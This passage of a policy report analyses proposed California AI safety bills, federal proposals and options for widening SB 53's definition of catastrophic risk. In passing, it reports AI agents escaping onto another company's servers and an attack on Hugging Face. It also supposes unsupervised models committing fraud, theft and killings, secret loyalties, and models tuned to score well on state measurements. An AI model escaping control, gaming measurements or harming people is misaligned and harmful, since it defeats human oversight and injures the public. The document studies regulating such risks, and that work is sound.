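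California already has laws to support outside testing. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for independent organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. But the profession is young. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning what evaluators do and where their work can go wrong.

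### AB 1

AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would rewrite and rename SB 53. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argues in her summary of the *ASSURE Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents therefore comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

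| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | One hour |
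| Risk assessment before internal use | Depends on the developer's framework | Required |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | No | Yes, assigned by the state |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes, from the Office of Emergency Services |

The spending test would cover companies that spend billions of dollars on research but have nothing to sell yet. SB 53 largely misses these companies, and they might be the most likely to keep their best models for internal use. The new computing threshold matches the EU AI Act's, so it would still exclude the small open model that British researchers trained to persuade people.

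The most important change for automated AI research is to the definition of catastrophic risk. In *RTFB*, a newsletter post on the bills, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises AB 1 as treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Legislators could do this in two ways. If they added self-improvement to the harm categories, a developer would have to assess it only where it could lead to harm on the statutory scale in a single incident. If they made it a catastrophic risk in its own right, the developer would have to assess it even if it foresaw no particular disaster. Mowshowitz's summary suggests the second approach, under which the company whose research models arrive faster than anyone can review them would clearly have a risk to assess.

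How much this covers depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined. The governor's announcement describes an AI model that "can design its own successor without human input". No large developer was known to have reached that point in 2026, and a duty that began only at that point would begin too late. A definition that included any use of AI in building a new model would already cover every large developer, but the assessments might become routine paperwork.

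A workable definition probably has to use something measurable, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without human review, or the pace of progress compared with an earlier period. But staff can change the share by giving AI different tasks, and Anthropic and METR disagreed about the pace of progress.

Requiring developers to assess a model before using it internally would close a gap in SB 53, which lets them choose when to do so. It would also make disputes over what counts as "extensive" use much less important. Lawmakers would still have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, because a developer that retrains its research agents every night can't fully assess them each time.

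State-assigned evaluators would also address the problem that developers who hire their own auditors can choose lenient ones, and that auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. Working inside the company, evaluators could notice things that never appear in a quarterly summary, such as an executive's private access to a model without safeguards. But they would depend on the company for explanations, and some might hope to work there later. Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also bring more companies under the law, so the state might need many evaluators at once.

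AB 1 would require companies to report incidents like the attack on Hugging Face within 24 hours. That requirement would not have stopped the attack if OpenAI learned of it only afterwards, as the state alleges. The earlier escapes are a better argument for the bill, because if OpenAI had been required to report them, the state could have used an emergency order to demand information or containment before the agents reached another company's servers.

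### SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is about the speed of AI development. Senator Josh Becker introduced it, and its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures.

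Under the California bill, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power that goes to research, require that a minimum share go to reducing risk, and delay the internal use of new models that automate AI research. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome measures. Mowshowitz says the bill could lead to limits on how fast capabilities advance, and even to absolute limits. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving companies and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

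Becker fears "explosive growth in capabilities that would blow through our ability to control it" (Focal News, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, argues that competition stops companies from using safety practices they already know about. He says companies "are not willing to risk falling behind" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A limit on all the leading companies would remove their fear of falling behind one another.

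However, a developer could meet a cap on research's share of computing power without cutting research, by expanding its other uses. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for research, 10 for reducing risk and 40 for customers. If the state caps research at 40%, the developer can cut its research to 40 units, or keep all 50 and expand the total to 125 by serving more customers. A company with a fast-growing business might hardly be affected, while a company with no customers would have to give up most of its research. Quarterly adjustments could tighten the limit, but the office would always be reacting to growth that had already happened.

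The effect on progress also depends on what counts as research. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, halving the computing power available for experiments slows useful research by about 29%. Doubling the amount of AI labour would make up the loss. But AI labour also runs on chips, so the developer can't escape the cap this way if it covers that computing power too. The rules for what counts towards the cap might therefore matter more than the percentage it sets.

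Developers would have many opportunities to relabel their work. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, for example, grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. A company could describe such training as reducing risk, or count its own research agents as customers. An evaluator can check which chips ran which job but would find it harder to verify the job's purpose. According to Mowshowitz, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon said that AB 1 seemed good but that SB 27's fractional caps worried him.

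The state could instead measure the pace of progress, which a company can't change by reclassifying work. But METR's estimates of the recent acceleration varied widely with the method, so a company could find a respectable analysis that put it under the limit.

A delay before new models are allowed to do research would be simpler to enforce and would give time for review. Suppose a developer takes three months to build a research model, and each model then helps to build the next. A three-month wait would lengthen the cycle to six months. Progress would slow by less than half, because people and older models would keep working during the wait, as they did when OpenAI restricted its own use of Astra.

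### SB 11, SB 13 and the timetable

Mowshowitz describes SB 11, the strictest of the four bills, as an outright moratorium. It appears to be Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. A pause avoids the problem of computing shares, but the legislature would still have to define exactly which research must stop.

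Mowshowitz believes SB 13 would build on AB 1. SB 13 seems to be McNerney's other measure, which would require outside evaluators established under an earlier law, presumably SB 813, to oversee AI development continuously. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the package would also create safety standards and ensure emergency shutdown plans.

All four bills were still proposals on 8 December. The session's main work begins on 4 January 2027, and California's constitution normally prevents a committee from hearing a bill until the 31st day after its introduction. Political conditions look favourable, since Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

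Even so, the bills could take effect too late. An ordinary California bill signed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless two thirds of each house vote to pass it as an urgency measure. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher soon after that date, and Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

### What the bills do about the other risks

Limits on automated research could indirectly reduce concentration of power, because a company that can't accelerate its research freely is less likely to gain a decisive lead. State-assigned evaluators might find a secret loyalty, and SB 27's monthly reports could show that a company was devoting unusual resources to models it didn't sell. But limits on research could also protect an existing lead if they slowed every company by the same proportion.

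AB 1 would require developers to assess more models for catastrophic risk, more often and with outside observers, but it would not help with risks outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Bauer-Kahan's summary includes no new duty to assess election manipulation, lawful surveillance or the loss of human influence. White reports that Becker mentioned risks to jobs and the economy when he announced SB 27, but the bill's main powers concern computing resources and the deployment of models.

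Other proposals from the same day come closer to these risks. Bonta supports a bill to ban the sale of sensitive personal data for AI training. The ban might make manipulation slightly less effective, though tailoring messages to individuals added little to persuasion in the British experiments. Assemblymember Maggy Krell proposed a constitutional amendment to bar AI from replacing human lawmaking. This addresses part of gradual disempowerment directly, but legislators who voted for whatever their AI systems drafted might still comply with it. The amendment needs approval from two thirds of each house and a majority of voters.

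### Proposals in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The article objects that existing systems already have the precursor traits. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban would cover a campaign that used today's chatbots to manipulate voters.

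IFP recommends a lighter federal approach. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and the center would write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI. The guidelines could spread good practice, but a company racing its competitors could ignore them.

Congress could also pass a law that cancels state AI laws and blocks new ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

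Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor that states may exceed. If Congress instead made SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk a national ceiling, states could no longer regulate the risks it leaves out, and AB 1 and SB 27 would probably fail.

### Five ways to widen the definition

A risk must pass every test in the definition to count as catastrophic, so relaxing one test would add only the risks that fail that test alone. The false rumours about polling stations fail several tests, so they would still be excluded if only one were relaxed.

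| Change, with the other tests left alone | Large-scale manipulation | Automated AI research | Concentration of power | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the risk to the harm categories | If it causes mass casualties or losses in one incident | If it leads to such a disaster | Violent coups, even closely directed ones | No |
| Lower the harm threshold | Smaller frauds by unsupervised models | Some costly sabotage | Less deadly coups by unsupervised models | No |
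| Drop the single-incident requirement | Frauds spread over many victims | Little change | Killings by unsupervised models over months | No |
| Add a catch-all for comparable harms | Perhaps a stolen election | Perhaps a loss of control over research | Probably a coup, perhaps a bloodless one | Doubtful |
| Require measurement without a harm test | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

**Adding a category** is the most precise change and gives companies the clearest notice. The laws would then cover the riot that followed false rumours, and an attack on a legislature by drones whose human operators approved each shot. Adding a category achieves little for harms that involve no deaths, injuries or financial damage. AB 1 can avoid this limit only if it treats recursive self-improvement as a risk in its own right, and lawmakers could treat unlawful seizures of power the same way.

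**Lowering the harm threshold** would extend the laws to smaller versions of the disasters they already cover. With a threshold of $10 million, the $1.2 billion investment fraud would qualify even if each week of it, which cost victims $50 million, counted as a separate incident. However low the threshold, it would not cover a stolen election in which nobody is hurt. The change could also create much more work for developers and the state. If incidents become ten times as common each time the loss is a tenth as large, lowering the threshold from $1 billion to $10 million would give them 100 times as many incidents to consider.

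**Dropping the single-incident requirement** would settle the argument over fraud. It would also cover a case in which a regime's unsupervised drones killed 60 dissidents one at a time. Without a replacement, though, harms might add up until almost every popular product qualified. If 200 million people used a model, thefts by its agents averaging just over $5 per user would total more than $1 billion. California could follow its own theft law and add together only harms that arise from one plan. A common cause, such as the same flaw, might be a better test for AI models because they may have no plan.

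**A catch-all** could cover harms that nobody has thought of, but its reach depends on its exact wording. Adding "democratic institutions" to the clause in SB 1047 would make it fit a stolen election better, but companies and courts would then have to decide how much damage to an institution is comparable to 50 casualties. The clause would probably still not cover a lawful monopoly or 20 years of ordinary automation.

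A vague definition does limited damage in a disclosure law, but it would be a more serious objection under AB 1, because emergency orders might depend on that definition. A shutdown could cost a company millions of dollars a day and cut off its customers, which might include hospitals.

**A duty to measure and report** avoids the harm threshold because no one has to decide whether a catastrophe is foreseeable. Developers could report how far their models shift people's opinions on a balanced set of issues, how much of their research is completed by AI without review, who can change a model's weights, and how much work their agents do without human approval.

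Measurement suits the uncertainty about these risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they respond too early, but may expose society to serious harm if they wait. Measurements would give them evidence without committing them to a remedy, and would cost much less than a cap if the risk turned out to be small.

Reports also have limits. Companies may tune their models to do well on whatever the state measures, as they already do with benchmarks. Measurements of political persuasion would have to stay factual to survive a First Amendment challenge. Developers also can't see how much authority their customers' staff still have.

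Legislators could use separate definitions, requiring measurements for a long list of risks and allowing emergency orders only for a short one. They could move a risk from the first list to the second when the evidence justified it. For this to work, SB 53's yearly review would have to extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Supporters and objections

AB 1 and SB 27 attracted unusual support from people who work on AI. Mowshowitz endorses both, although he says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier. He reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both bills based on what he has heard, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls them urgent and hopes Google will support them. Wolfe and Nanda were speaking for themselves, not their employers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned in 2018 about describing AI development as a race, also praised the bills. Robert Rivas,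 the Assembly's speaker, is a co-author of AB 1.

Organised opposition will probably come from the trade groups that opposed SB 53 in 2025. A common complaint is that rules like these protect large companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This argument is convincing for SB 27, but less so for AB 1, whose lower thresholds could bring in smaller developers that find outside oversight harder to afford.

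Companies might also leave. California's executive order says that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state, so it has a lot to lose. Moving would not free a company from every California rule. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers treat pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although nearly all of those pigs are raised elsewhere. A similar approach could work for models sold to Californians. A limit on research inside a Texas data centre would be harder to defend, especially if the resulting model was never used outside it. Companies have stayed partly because their researchers live in California, and automated research could make that matter less.

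A limit in one state also can't bind developers in China. If the five companies slowed down and their foreign rivals did not, the world might get the same capabilities a little later from developers with fewer safeguards. Supporters can answer that the American companies are ahead and that a short delay would use up only part of their lead. That argument holds for a delay of months but not for an indefinite one.

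Some safety research could slow down too. Researchers often need the newest models to study new dangers, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that AI can speed up some of this work. SB 27's minimum share of computing power for reducing risk would partly solve this. If the minimum were 10%, a developer that used 5% of its computing power for this work would have to double that share. But a delay on using new models for AI research could still hold up safety work. Exempting safety work from the delay would solve that problem, but it would also make it more tempting to relabel other research as safety work.

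The most serious objection to the bills is that they would create a new form of concentrated power. The Office of Emergency Services is part of the governor's office, so a governor could threaten to shut down the models of a company that had criticised him, or delay one company's research but not its rival's. The federal government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows that this concern is realistic. SB 27's requirement for findings offers some protection. Lawmakers could also make emergency orders expire within days unless a court renewed them, and require the office to publish its reasons once the danger had passed. These checks would have to work mainly after an order was given, when the company could challenge it and the public could see the reasons for it, because the state would need to be able to act quickly against an escaped model.
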